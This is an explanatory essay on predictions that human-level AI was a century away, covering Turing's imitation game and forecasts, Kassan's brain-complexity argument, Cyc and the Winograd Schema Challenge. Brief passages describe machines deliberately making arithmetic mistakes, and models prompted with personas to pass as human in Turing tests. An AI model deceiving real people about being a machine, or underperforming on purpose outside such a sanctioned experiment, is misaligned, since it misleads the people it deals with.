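# Predictions that artificial intelligence was a century away, and the test of fooling a child or an adult in conversation

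## What do these predictions claim, and what counts as fooling someone?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what otherwise takes a human mind, such as playing chess, understanding speech, diagnosing an illness or holding a conversation. Since the first electronic computers, people have predicted when AI will reach various goals, and many have expected the decisive achievement to be very far off. A century forecast is a prediction that machines will not reach a stated ability for about a hundred years or more. That ability may be human-level intelligence, consciousness, or just holding a conversation without being recognized as a machine. The usual test of conversation is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. In it, a machine tries to pass for a person in writing.

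Some century forecasts are recent. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) asked a group of technologists when we will have computers as capable as the brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered 2029. Robin Hanson, who had written a book about a future economy of copied brains, answered a century or so if engineers learn to emulate brains in software, and two to four centuries if they do not.

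To check an answer like Hanson's, a reader needs to know which ability the forecaster thinks machines will lack, what test would show that they have it, how long the forecast covers, and how sure the forecaster is. Most century forecasts are clear about the time and vague about the rest. Hanson did better than most because he added that computers as capable as brains would displace brains in almost all jobs, which people could at least observe.

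Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, changed the magazine's question to ask when machines would be "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and answered that this would take well over 100 years and maybe many hundred. (A machine on a level with a dog might take 50 to 100 years.) The rewording added consciousness, and there is no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious. "Recognizably" implies an observer, but Brooks did not say who that would be or how they would judge. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* offers the opinion that AI is centuries away from matching human intelligence, and names no test.

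Lifeboat Foundation's *By 2029 no computer — or “machine intelligence” — will have passed* reprints a bet from 2002. The bet can be checked, though it is not a century forecast. To pass by the 2029 deadline, a computer must converse on any subject within human experience at least as competently as a person. Judges communicate with a computer and a person by text alone.

None of these forecasters gave a probability, which makes them harder to score, because someone who was 60% sure and wrong made a smaller mistake than someone who was 99% sure and wrong. Brooks's forecast could fail on any day before 2117 but cannot come true until then.

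### Two meanings of strong and weak AI

The terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" cause a good deal of confusion. The philosopher Searle (1980) used them in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* for two views about how computers relate to minds. On the weak view, a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, useful for stating and testing hypotheses precisely. On the strong view, a computer with the right program is a mind that literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them. Searle objected only to strong AI. In his Chinese room argument against it, a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding any Chinese.

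So for Searle neither term named a kind of machine. Later writers used strong AI to mean a machine that has a mind and weak AI to mean a machine that only simulates thinking. The terms are now commonly used without reference to minds. Strong AI means a machine with general human-level ability, and weak (or narrow) AI means a machine that does one kind of task.

Sources disagree about whether to call a machine that passes the Turing test strong AI or weak AI. TechRadar's *Depth of knowledge* describes strong AI as a system that can fool the judges in a Turing test, and contrasts it with AI that solves single problems. Kirkpatrick and Klingner (2004), in *Turing's Imitation Game*, a write-up of a computer science class at Berkeley, take Searle to hold that a machine that passes the test has shown only weak AI.

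Suppose someone had predicted in 2004 that there would be "no weak AI for a century". In the common sense of "weak AI", the prediction was already false. Kirkpatrick and Klingner could already list MYCIN, a program from 1979 that diagnosed some diseases at least as well as doctors, and Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as well as commercial dictation software and vision systems that sorted the mail. In the sense that comes from Searle, the prediction means that no machine will convincingly simulate human thinking before 2104, which can be tested by having people talk to machines. The forecaster would still have to say how much human thinking a machine must simulate, because Searle himself discussed a program that was already a simulation of a sort. It was written by Roger Schank's group at Yale and answered questions about short restaurant stories.

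The prediction "no strong AI for a century" is hard to interpret because "strong AI" has two meanings. In common use it means general ability, so evidence of what machines can do bears directly on the prediction. In Searle's sense it means having a mind, and he argued that giving the right answers does not establish that a machine has one.

In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Scaruffi (2018) was ready to say that machine intelligence is "already here" or will "never" arrive, depending on what the questioner meant by it. If a machine only has to do one thing that people do, then every household appliance is already intelligent. Scaruffi estimated that a system that could stand in for people in virtually all cognitive tasks was roughly 200,000 years away.

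### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth debating, and replaced it with a game. In the first version, which has no machine, an interrogator (C) questions a man (A) and a woman (B), known to the interrogator only as X and Y, and must say at the end which is which. The two sit apart from the interrogator, and their answers are typed so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, though the man can claim to be truthful too.

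Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as in the game between the man and the woman. That comparison is the whole criterion, and it sets no time limit or percentage. The famous figures of five minutes and 70% belong to a separate forecast in the same paper, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*.

The interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's specimen questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The witness (Turing's word for the hidden party being questioned) waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct total is 105721. The error may well be deliberate. Turing argues later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

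Turing was less careful about who is imitating whom. Read literally, his instructions have the machine take the man's part and try to pass for a woman, yet a few pages later he has a man playing B, the woman's role. Most later experimenters have ignored sex and had a machine and a person each claim to be the human. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) objects that none of the many studies claiming to run Turing's test had followed his instructions.

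This simplified game with two witnesses is the three-party test. The interrogator talks to a person and a machine and must pick out the person. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one partner and says whether it is a person or a machine. Turing compares this form to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has only learnt it by rote. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) also calls the two-party form "viva voce", and it calls the three-party form "parallel-paired".

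The three-party form is probably harder for the machine to pass. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give two reasons. First, the interrogator can compare the machine with a real person in the same test, rather than only with a mental picture of how people talk. Second, an interrogator in a two-party test does not know how many of the partners are machines, and so may wrongly call them all human.

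A score of 50% also means different things in three-party and two-party tests. In a three-party test, the win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Guessing gives 50%, so interrogators cannot tell a machine that scores 50% from a person. In a two-party test, the machine's score has to be compared with how often interrogators judge real people to be human, which is not 100% of the time. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier two-party experiment in which real people scored only 66%. OpenAI's GPT-4 model scored 49.7% with its best instructions, well below the human score.

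### What an organiser can change

Turing said little about the interrogators beyond calling them "average" in his forecast. Jones and Bergen used psychology undergraduates in one study and paid online participants in another. The students did somewhat better, possibly because they could quiz a fellow student about campus slang or places to eat. Judges do not have to take part in the conversation. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people judged transcripts of other people's interrogations in a "displaced" test, and AI models judged the same transcripts in an "inverted" test. A judge reading a transcript lacks the interrogator's main advantage, the ability to follow up on a suspicious answer.

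Organisers have allowed different amounts of time for the conversation. Players of the online game "Human or Not?" had two minutes. Jones and Bergen allowed five minutes in their main studies and fifteen in a later one, and Wellyanto and colleagues allowed up to ten.

Turing ruled out voices, and including them makes a large difference. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) played recorded conversations to listeners, who judged whether one of the speakers was human. None of the nine speech systems tested passed. Listeners took them for human in 7% to 31% of trials, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. The systems, which date from 2025 or before, came close to human level in their grasp of the conversation, but their rhythm, emotion and manner mostly gave them away. Anyone who forecasts that no machine will "converse like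 a person" should specify whether typed conversation counts.

What counts as fooling someone also depends on what the interrogator knows. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones explains that the interrogators know one witness is a human and the other an AI. They are therefore on their guard, as a stranger answering a message online may not be. Wellyanto and colleagues went further and had a machine imitate one of the researchers in front of that researcher's own friends and colleagues. Organisers can also make the machine's task easier by narrowing the subject. According to Physics World's *The Turing Test 2.0*, the organisers of an early contest for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, limited the talk to party conversation.

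The pass mark has caused the most disagreement. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges at an event in Britain, and its promoters announced that a program had passed the Turing test. Their 30% threshold came from Turing's forecast. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman”*, objected that Turing never made any such number the condition for passing, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* makes the same objection. A 30% mark is also low. Jones and Bergen's online participants picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that works by simple rules, over a real person in 27% of games.

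A 50% mark has its own weakness, because bored interrogators who choose at random will also produce 50%. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA for this reason. If people can identify ELIZA as a machine well above chance but can't identify the newer machine, inattention alone doesn't explain the result.

### Three parts a child can play

The Goostman program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, but its judges were adults. This persona helped because it lowered what the judges could expect. AirVectors, a personal website, notes that a boy of that age writing in a second language has an excuse for misunderstanding questions and not knowing things. Vladimir Veselov, one of the programmers, said much the same about the choice of age.

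Fooling a child is a separate achievement. The child is the interrogator, and the machine may present itself as another child, an adult or anything else. Goostman's score came from adults, so it is not evidence that children are easier to deceive, though they may be.

Turing also wrote about a child as the model for building the machine. He suggested programming something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it, partly by rewards and punishments and partly through language. He had taught one such "child-machine" a few things, but admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. A machine educated this way could later pose as an adult in conversation with adults.

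Engineers now make conversational machines mainly by training them rather than by writing out rules. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next piece more likely. This is repeated over an enormous quantity of writing. Further training, with feedback on the model's replies, then usually shapes it for conversation. The user supplies a set of written instructions, called a prompt, and the model composes each message from the prompt and the conversation so far. In their plain prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and they included the rules of the game and some recent news. Their persona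 prompt also told it to act as a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They delayed the machine's messages according to length, presumably because people take time to type.

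## What did Turing predict for fifty and for a hundred years?

Between 1950 and 1952, Turing gave three forecasts of how machines would do in conversation. Two were for the end of the twentieth century, and the third was for 2052 at the earliest.

Turing's best-known prediction is in his 1950 paper. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers, with a storage capacity of about a billion, to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He also believed that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He presented both beliefs as conjectures and admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for them. He thought the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting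 until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

Turing measured storage in binary digits, or bits, so his billion is about 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer held about 165,000 bits, which means he was counting on a 6,000-fold increase. He based the billion on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from ten billion bits to a million billion. He favored the low end and thought that people use only a very small fraction of that capacity for the higher kinds of thinking. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at two billion bits.

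Personal computers with about as much memory as Turing predicted became common around the end of the millennium, according to *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009). Near the end of the fifty years, *What Next?*, a list of research goals for computing, judged his technology forecast "astonishingly accurate" and his forecast for machine intelligence optimistic. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) found that interrogators made the wrong identification as often as he had predicted only with GPT-4. This result came two decades late, and GPT-4 was several orders of magnitude larger than he had expected. Turing was therefore about right on how much memory computers would have, but he greatly underestimated how much they would need, at least with the methods engineers have used so far.

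### Where the 30% mark comes from

An interrogator who is right at most 70% of the time is wrong at least 30% of the time. In a three-party test, a wrong answer means the interrogator took the machine for the human, so the forecast amounts to a win rate of at least 30% for the machine, compared with 50% if the interrogator guessed at random.

The gap between those two numbers is larger than it may look. Suppose 40% of interrogators recognize the machine and the rest guess at random. Half of the other 60% will guess right, so overall accuracy will be 70%. Turing's forecast could therefore come true even if two in five interrogators were certain, and correct, about which witness was the machine.

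Turing never said that such a machine would have passed. His criterion was the error rate in the game between a man and a woman, and he gave no figure for that game. According to *What Next?*, the judge in that game seems to be right about 70% of the time. If so, a machine with a 30% win rate does exactly as well as the man and meets the criterion. This would be the best argument for a 30% pass mark, but checking it would require running the man-and-woman game with the same interrogators.

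Without that baseline, 50% is easier to defend. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) prefers it, and *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) also finds 30% too low. The lower figure has survived all the same. For *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025), visitors to a science festival tried to tell AI-written art criticism from human work, and the paper compares the result with "Turing's original benchmark of 30%". (The visitors were right 51.4% of the time, so the choice of mark hardly mattered.)

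Turing's choice of an "average" interrogator makes the forecast easier to fulfil. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, suggests two reasons for this choice. The first is that Turing had reason to think experts would be biased against the machine, since he had written in 1948 that we are less tempted to see intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. The second is that if ordinary people could no longer pick out the machine, this would mark a change in how the public saw machines, which was the subject of his other conjecture.

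### The jury test of 1952

Turing returned to the question on BBC radio in "Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?". He spoke with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who led the discussion. No recording survives, but the script does, and its catalogue entry, Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/B/6*, gives the broadcast dates as 14 and 23 January 1952. The BBC estimated that about 100,000 people heard the discussion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

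The test Turing described on air differs from the one in his paper. A jury questions a witness, who sends typewritten answers from a faraway room. The jurors should not be experts on machines. They may ask anything and may make accusations. Turing's example was "I put it to you that you are only pretending to be a man". The machine may use tricks, such as pausing before it answers or making spelling mistakes. To pass, it must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Turing gave no figure for that proportion and set no time limit.

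Because the jury deals with one witness at a time, this is a two-party test. Turing saw that jurors could avoid being fooled by saying "machine" every time, so he had each jury judge many times, sometimes with a real man as the witness. His concern was justified at a Loebner Prize contest in January 2000, where judges mistook people for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a person.

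Newman said he would like to be there for the match and perhaps make up some of the questions, but he supposed it was a long way off, "if the machine is to stand any chance with no questions barred". Turing replied: "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say." People usually remember Turing as an optimist, but here he predicted a wait of at least a century from the broadcast, until January 2052 or later.

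### Do the forecasts conflict?

Taken literally, Turing's two predictions conflict. A machine that wins 30% of its games in 2000 stands some chance, but Turing also agreed that no machine would stand any chance before 2052. Newman's condition of "no questions barred" doesn't remove the conflict, because the 1950 game barred no questions either.

The two predictions are consistent if Newman meant a chance of passing the whole test. The 1950 forecast gives the interrogator five minutes and lets the machine fail in seven games out of ten. The jury has no time limit and can keep pressing a witness who gives a weak answer. Newman also wanted to set some of the questions himself, and as a professor of mathematics who worked with the Manchester computer, he was not an average interrogator. On this reading, Turing expected machines to fool a fair number of people briefly by about 2000, and to survive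 serious questioning no earlier than 2052. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, takes a similar view and calls it a myth that Turing predicted a pass around the beginning of this century.

Calling it a myth is too strong, because Turing made a similar prediction on 15 May 1951, in one of a series of BBC talks on computers described in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016). He thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or the machine was answering. He compared the questioning to an oral examination and did not mention five minutes or 70%. If guessing is extremely difficult, accuracy must be close to 50%, and most people would call that a pass.

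Eight months later, Turing was talking about a century. Perhaps he had a gentler examiner in mind in 1951 or had become less hopeful. A slip of the tongue is less likely, since the speakers were reading from a script to which he had made more changes than anyone else. The evidence doesn't settle the matter. The 1950 forecast is the fairest one to hold him to, because it is the only one that specifies the judge, the time and the score.

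Turing's 1950 forecast was for about 2000. His 1952 forecast is a lower bound, so one successful machine before 2052 would refute it, and nothing can confirm it until then. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt as the human in 73% of five-minute games, which far exceeds what Turing forecast in 1950. Five-minute games are much weaker evidence about the forecast he gave Newman in 1952.

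### Jefferson's objections

The imitation game might not have been a conversation without Jefferson. According to Gonçalves, Turing was happy with chess as a first test of machine intelligence until Jefferson and the scholar Michael Polanyi objected between June and December 1949. Turing's critics thought chess unimpressive because it follows rules, and wanted to see a machine master language.

In his Lister Oration of June 1949, Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had done so. On the BBC that September, he ridiculed the idea of a mechanical tortoise. Jones reports him imagining that a real tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Gonçalves thinks that Turing's game between a man and a woman mirrors this comparison of a real animal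 with an imitation.

Turing answered Jefferson's lecture in his 1950 paper. He argued that if we can be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine, the same is true of other people. To avoid endless argument, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an examiner asking a machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its sonnet. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan, and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as an "easy contrivance". The comparison with other people is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it gives no positive reason to think that the machine feels anything. Turing conceded that there was some mystery about consciousness.

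In the broadcast Jefferson put more weight on the body, arguing that hunger, fatigue, sexual urges and worries about tax all affect how people think, and that a machine has none of them. Turing said that he had no plans to teach a machine to throw "temperamental scenes", but he expected teaching to produce some emotional effects anyway. These would be recognizable as variations on human emotions but distinctly different, so a machine in one of his imitation tests would "have to do quite a bit of acting". The need to pass as a creature with a different body, as well as to think, may partly explain why he thought a hundred years necessary.

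They also disagreed about size. Jefferson put the brain at ten to fifteen thousand million nerve cells and the computer at half a million digits, so it would take 20,000 or more such machines to match the number of cells. He thought that even then the result wouldn't be much like human thought. Turing replied that size was what mattered, and that with enough extra storage the existing computer could do any task that any machine could do. Newman was more worried about speed, and thought it very unlikely that engineers would ever make computers more than a thousand or two times faster, though they have since gone far beyond that.

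Jefferson also objected that, ever since Descartes, people had been promising an artificial man in three or four years, or maybe fifty.

### Educating a child machine

Somebody had to write the billion digits of program. Turing could produce about a thousand digits a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, provided they threw nothing away (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion). He wanted a faster method, so he proposed the child machine.

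Turing reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a newborn brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. Programmers would then have to write only that mechanism, and teachers would supply the rest, with about as much work as educating a human child. Turing expected that nobody would get the child program right the first time, so the experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. It should be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change to correct it.

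In Turing's scheme, a reward makes the machine more likely to repeat what it has just done, and a punishment makes it less likely. Rewards and punishments could do only part of the teaching, because a pupil taught in no other way receives very little information, roughly no more than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The teacher would therefore also need a language for giving the machine instructions.

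Turing told the radio audience that his own machine had learnt very slowly and needed a great deal of intervention. When Jefferson asked whether Turing or the machine was learning, Turing said he supposed they both were.

Gonçalves argues that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass Turing's test. Another lecture, from about 1951, gives this some support, because in it Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it automatically grew into a form the teacher had planned. But the machine in the 1950 paper is "programmed for playing the game" and makes deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and in 1952 Turing allowed "all sorts of tricks". He clearly preferred a machine that learns, though it is hard to find a rule in his writing against preparing one for the test.

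Language models partly meet Turing's preference. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, counts them as close enough to the proof Turing wanted, because they learn from experience instead of following a script. They are still far from the child machine, which Turing modelled on the low-energy human cortex and expected people to teach much as they teach a child. However, a language model's initial training avoids the "Casabianca" problem, because every piece of text supplies the right answer as well as showing that a guess was wrong.

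## Why did sceptics think the brain was too complex to match?

Turing wanted to teach a child machine because writing out an adult mind by hand looked too slow. Half a century later, some sceptics thought the job was hopeless by any method because the brain has too many parts. The computer scientist Peter Kassan used numbers to argue this in *A.I. Gone Awry*, a 2006 article for the magazine Skeptic. He gave no date, so the article is not strictly a century forecast, but he called human-level AI a "mirage" and said natural language had so far been an "insurmountable barrier".

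In his January 2012 column in Scientific American, Michael Shermer, Skeptic's publisher, put human-level AI centuries away, for reasons much like Kassan's. He argued that neuroscientists had the complete wiring diagram of a roundworm's nervous system and still had no idea how the worm "thinks", and that a human mind is billions of times more complex.

### From synapses to lines of code

Kassan began with the cerebral cortex, which he put at 30 billion nerve cells (neurons) and a thousand trillion synapses, the connections between them. Synapses vary in speed and chemistry, so a realistic model needs a lot of data about each one, which Kassan estimated at tens of thousands to millions of numbers. According to the endnotes, which Skeptic reposted with the article in 2011, this range came from personal communications with two neuroscientists. Even at ten thousand numbers per synapse, a model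 of the cortex needs 10^15 × 10^4 = 10^19 numbers. A synapse can go through more than a thousand cycles a second, so a computer might have to process all those numbers a thousand times every second.

Kassan uses the same roundworm, *C. elegans*, to illustrate how far off this was. It has just over 300 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Biologists had studied it for some 40 years, but nobody had produced a computer model of its nervous system.

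He then calculated that if each synapse took only one line of code, a program to match the brain would have 10^15 lines, 25 million times his figure of 40 million for Microsoft Windows. Engineers measure what a program does in "function points", each worth about 125 lines, and the lowest error rate on record was about 2.5 errors per function point. A program of 10^15 lines would have 8 trillion function points and therefore about 20 trillion errors. Kassan also cited an industry expert who estimated that about two in three projects of only 100,000 function points fail outright. He concluded that the chance of finishing a brain program was "effectively zero". He did not expect faster computers to help, because nobody had a program to run on them.

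Kassan's multiplication is right so far, but he went wrong when he compared the cortex with the artificial neural networks of his day. He wrote that a typical network had 64 input neurons, about as many "hidden" neurons in the middle, and between one and 256 output neurons. He took three layers of 64, connected every neuron to every neuron in the next layer and the output neurons to one another, and got a maximum of about 17 million connections.

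That figure is 64 × 64 × 64 × 64, which is roughly the number of routes a signal could take from an input neuron through a hidden neuron to an output neuron and then to another output neuron. The number of connections is the sum of the links, not their product. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 links from the first layer to the second and another 4,096 from the second to the third. The links among the output neurons bring the total to about 12,200. Even with 256 output neurons, the total stays below 90,000.

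Kassan divided his 10^19 numbers by 17 million and claimed that the cortex was at least 600 billion times more complicated than any artificial neural network yet devised. He had counted a typical network, so "any" was too strong. His miscount also weakened his own case, since the correct count makes the gap more than a thousand times wider. The same calculation for Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, would divide by its 405 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections.

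| Network | Connections or weights | How many times more complicated the cortex is, on Kassan's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers of 64, Kassan's count | 17 million | 600 billion |
| The same network, counted correctly | 12,200 | 800 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 25 million |

By coincidence, the last ratio is the same as the one Kassan gave for Windows. By his measure, the cortex is still 25 million times more complicated than a model that interrogators in Jones and Bergen's tests picked as the human about as often as they picked the real person. Even if each synapse is reduced to a single number, the cortex would still have about 2,500 synapses for every weight in Llama.

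### The premise that failed

Kassan may have been right about what it would take to copy a cortex, but he wrongly assumed that a machine could converse only if engineers copied a brain or wrote the whole program by hand. Engineers later built machines that converse without doing either.

He conceded that the code could be fairly short if the data describing the cells and their connections held all the complexity, but he dismissed the distinction between program and data as unimportant. The distinction doesn't affect how much a computer has to store, but it matters a great deal to whether people can finish the work, because the failure rates and the 2.5 errors per function point describe projects in which people wrote the code. Training sets a language model's weights, so nobody has to write them, and the program that runs the training is tiny by comparison.

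In an endnote, Kassan quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's prediction that nobody would write programs of more than about 10 million lines without finding "a different way of thinking about and creating software". The limit was wrong, since Windows was already four times that size by Kassan's own figure, but training a network is a different way of creating software, and it gets around the problem of complexity.

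Kassan considered neural networks but rejected them because they were small and because an artificial neuron, which a single number can describe, is more like a logic gate than a living cell. The description was fair, and a weight in Llama is still just one number. But he had no reason to think that conversation depends on the details that the artificial neuron leaves out.

Flight was the favorite analogy of AI's supporters, but Kassan used it against them, arguing that there were jets and commercial airlines fifty years after the Wright brothers, while fifty years of AI had produced "nothing but promises and failures". *Artificial Intelligence Simulation, Not Synthesis*, a later article in Skeptic, gives the supporters' side of the analogy, which is that the Wrights, unlike many of their predecessors, did not try to copy how birds fly. The article grants that AI has produced some impressive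 results, but compares it to artificial grass, which simulates the real thing, and suggests that creating real intelligence may be "all but impossible". That objection doesn't apply to the Turing test, because a simulation can pass it.

Llama's score does not refute Kassan's conclusion about human-level intelligence as a whole, since a model can do well in five minutes of chat without having it. But he counted language among the things that no machine could yet manage, and his ratio gave no reason to expect that a network 25 million times simpler than the cortex could hold a conversation. There is little reason, then, to trust the ratio as a guide to the abilities that machines still lack.

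### The parade permit

Kassan made a separate argument about language, against programs that treat words as formal symbols and manipulate them by rules. He borrowed a pair of sentences, slightly reworded, from the computer scientist Terry Winograd's 1972 book *Understanding Natural Language*. In "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence," readers take "they" to mean the group. When "feared" replaces "advocated", readers take "they" to mean the committee, though the grammar is identical.

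Readers manage this because they know something about committees and protesters. An endnote credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with observing that in some imaginable world the committee advocates violence and the group fears it. Kassan concluded that no program could work out such sentences without a "knowledge base" about committees, marches and so on, and that the knowledge needed might be unlimited. He also saw a vicious circle, in which a program must analyze a sentence's grammar before it can find the meaning but needs the meaning to finish the analysis.

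The circularity is less of a problem than he suggested. Both sentences have the same grammatical structure, which a program can find without knowing who "they" are. Only the pronoun remains unresolved, and a program doesn't have to settle the grammar completely before it considers the meaning. His more serious point is that the program needs knowledge, and in 2006 there was strong evidence that nobody could supply it.

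### Cyc's missed dates

That evidence was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense as logical statements that a computer could reason with. Kassan called it perhaps the only serious attempt of its kind. Its stated goal was to have at least enough knowledge to pass an unrestricted Turing test.

Progress on Cyc was slow by design. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that a "person-century" of work had produced about a million handcrafted axioms covering roughly 100,000 concepts. That is 10,000 axioms per person per year, or about 40 per working day. Lenat expected the pace to change once Cyc had enough knowledge to learn by itself. mjtsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes an account of this plan in which a primed "knowledge pump" would let the system read texts and run its own scientific experiments.

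Kassan listed the dates, taking most of them from a 1993 book by the philosopher Jack Copeland. By 1994 Cyc was supposed to hold 30% to 50% of "consensus reality" (Kassan doubted that anyone could measure this) and to learn by reading online material. By 2001 its knowledge was supposed to be as broad and deep as a human's. A 1990 progress report was already more cautious. The best of its three scenarios offered only a foundation for "true A.I.", with 2015 as the date. In 2002, a year after the main deadline, the project's website still quoted Lenat as saying it was "on the threshold of success". His chief collaborator, R. V. Guha, had left in 1994 and told a reporter that people generally viewed Cyc as a failure.

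The forecasts still had not come true after two more decades, though Cyc found some commercial use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how a company called Lucid used it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. The system was meant to give a clear chain of reasoning for each choice. But Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc*, counts 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years over 40 years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Liu also criticises the company behind Cyc for its secrecy, which makes the system hard for outsiders to judge. Wolfram (2023) is kinder in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, calling Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it.

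For a sceptic in 2006, Cyc's record was better evidence than the synapse count. Lenat had made dated predictions, worked for two decades with a large staff to meet them, and missed them. This is strong evidence that people cannot write down common sense by hand in any reasonable time. It provides very little evidence about whether a machine could pick up the same knowledge from text, which nobody had yet tried on a large scale.

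### How language models came to solve the sentences

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque turned Winograd's example into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which he hoped would replace the Turing test. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, several of whom helped build the test, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Each item is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because "it" is too large in one sentence and too small in the other. The organizers pick one sentence of each pair at random and ask what the pronoun refers to.

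The pairing makes the test hard to cheat. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it gets one wrong and scores 50%, the same as guessing. Levesque also ruled out pairs that word associations could settle, such as one containing "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

For several years the results supported Kassan. At the only contest, in 2016, six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems taken from published writing. The best got 58% right, and most of the others relied on hand-coded knowledge and did no better than chance. One later program shows that the difficulty lay in preparing the problems. Its reasoning procedure solved 84% of the Winograd sentences when a person prepared the input and supplied the background knowledge, but fewer than half when software did the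 preparation.

Then language models overtook the hand-built systems within about three years. On the standard set of 273 sentences, OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 70.7% in 2019. Later that year, the model RoBERTa reached 90.1% after further training on thousands of similar sentences. GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 without that extra training. People score about 92%.

A language model can solve these sentences by estimating how likely a piece of text is, which is what it was trained to do. In one common method, the tester replaces "they" with each candidate in turn, giving "because the committee advocated violence" and "because the group advocated violence". The model assigns a probability to each word after the candidate, given everything before that word. The tester multiplies these probabilities (in practice, adds their logarithms) and takes the candidate with the higher total as the model's answer.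 Text in which committees fear violence and protesters advocate it was common enough to affect the training, and whatever the model learned about committees is spread through its weights rather than stored as a list of facts.

So Kassan was right that the sentences call for information about the world, but wrong that somebody would have to supply it as a knowledge base. The models' success doesn't settle whether they have common sense. Kocijan and colleagues say they were wrong to think that the task required commonsense reasoning. Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques without addressing the problem of understanding. About 14% of the 273 sentences turned out to be solvable from simple word patterns.

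Some of the sentences had also leaked into training data. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) note in *WinoWhat* that one public collection of training text contains 58% of the original challenge. They worked mainly with WinoGrande, a much larger successor with about 44,000 items, and reworded its sentences so that the missing noun came at the end. All ten of the older open models they tested did worse on the new versions, with the largest Llama 2 model falling from 78% to 70%. Memorization explained little of the drop. Some of it may have come from the scoring, because the rewording changed which words counted towards the score, but the new wording would have made little difference to a reader who understood the sentences.

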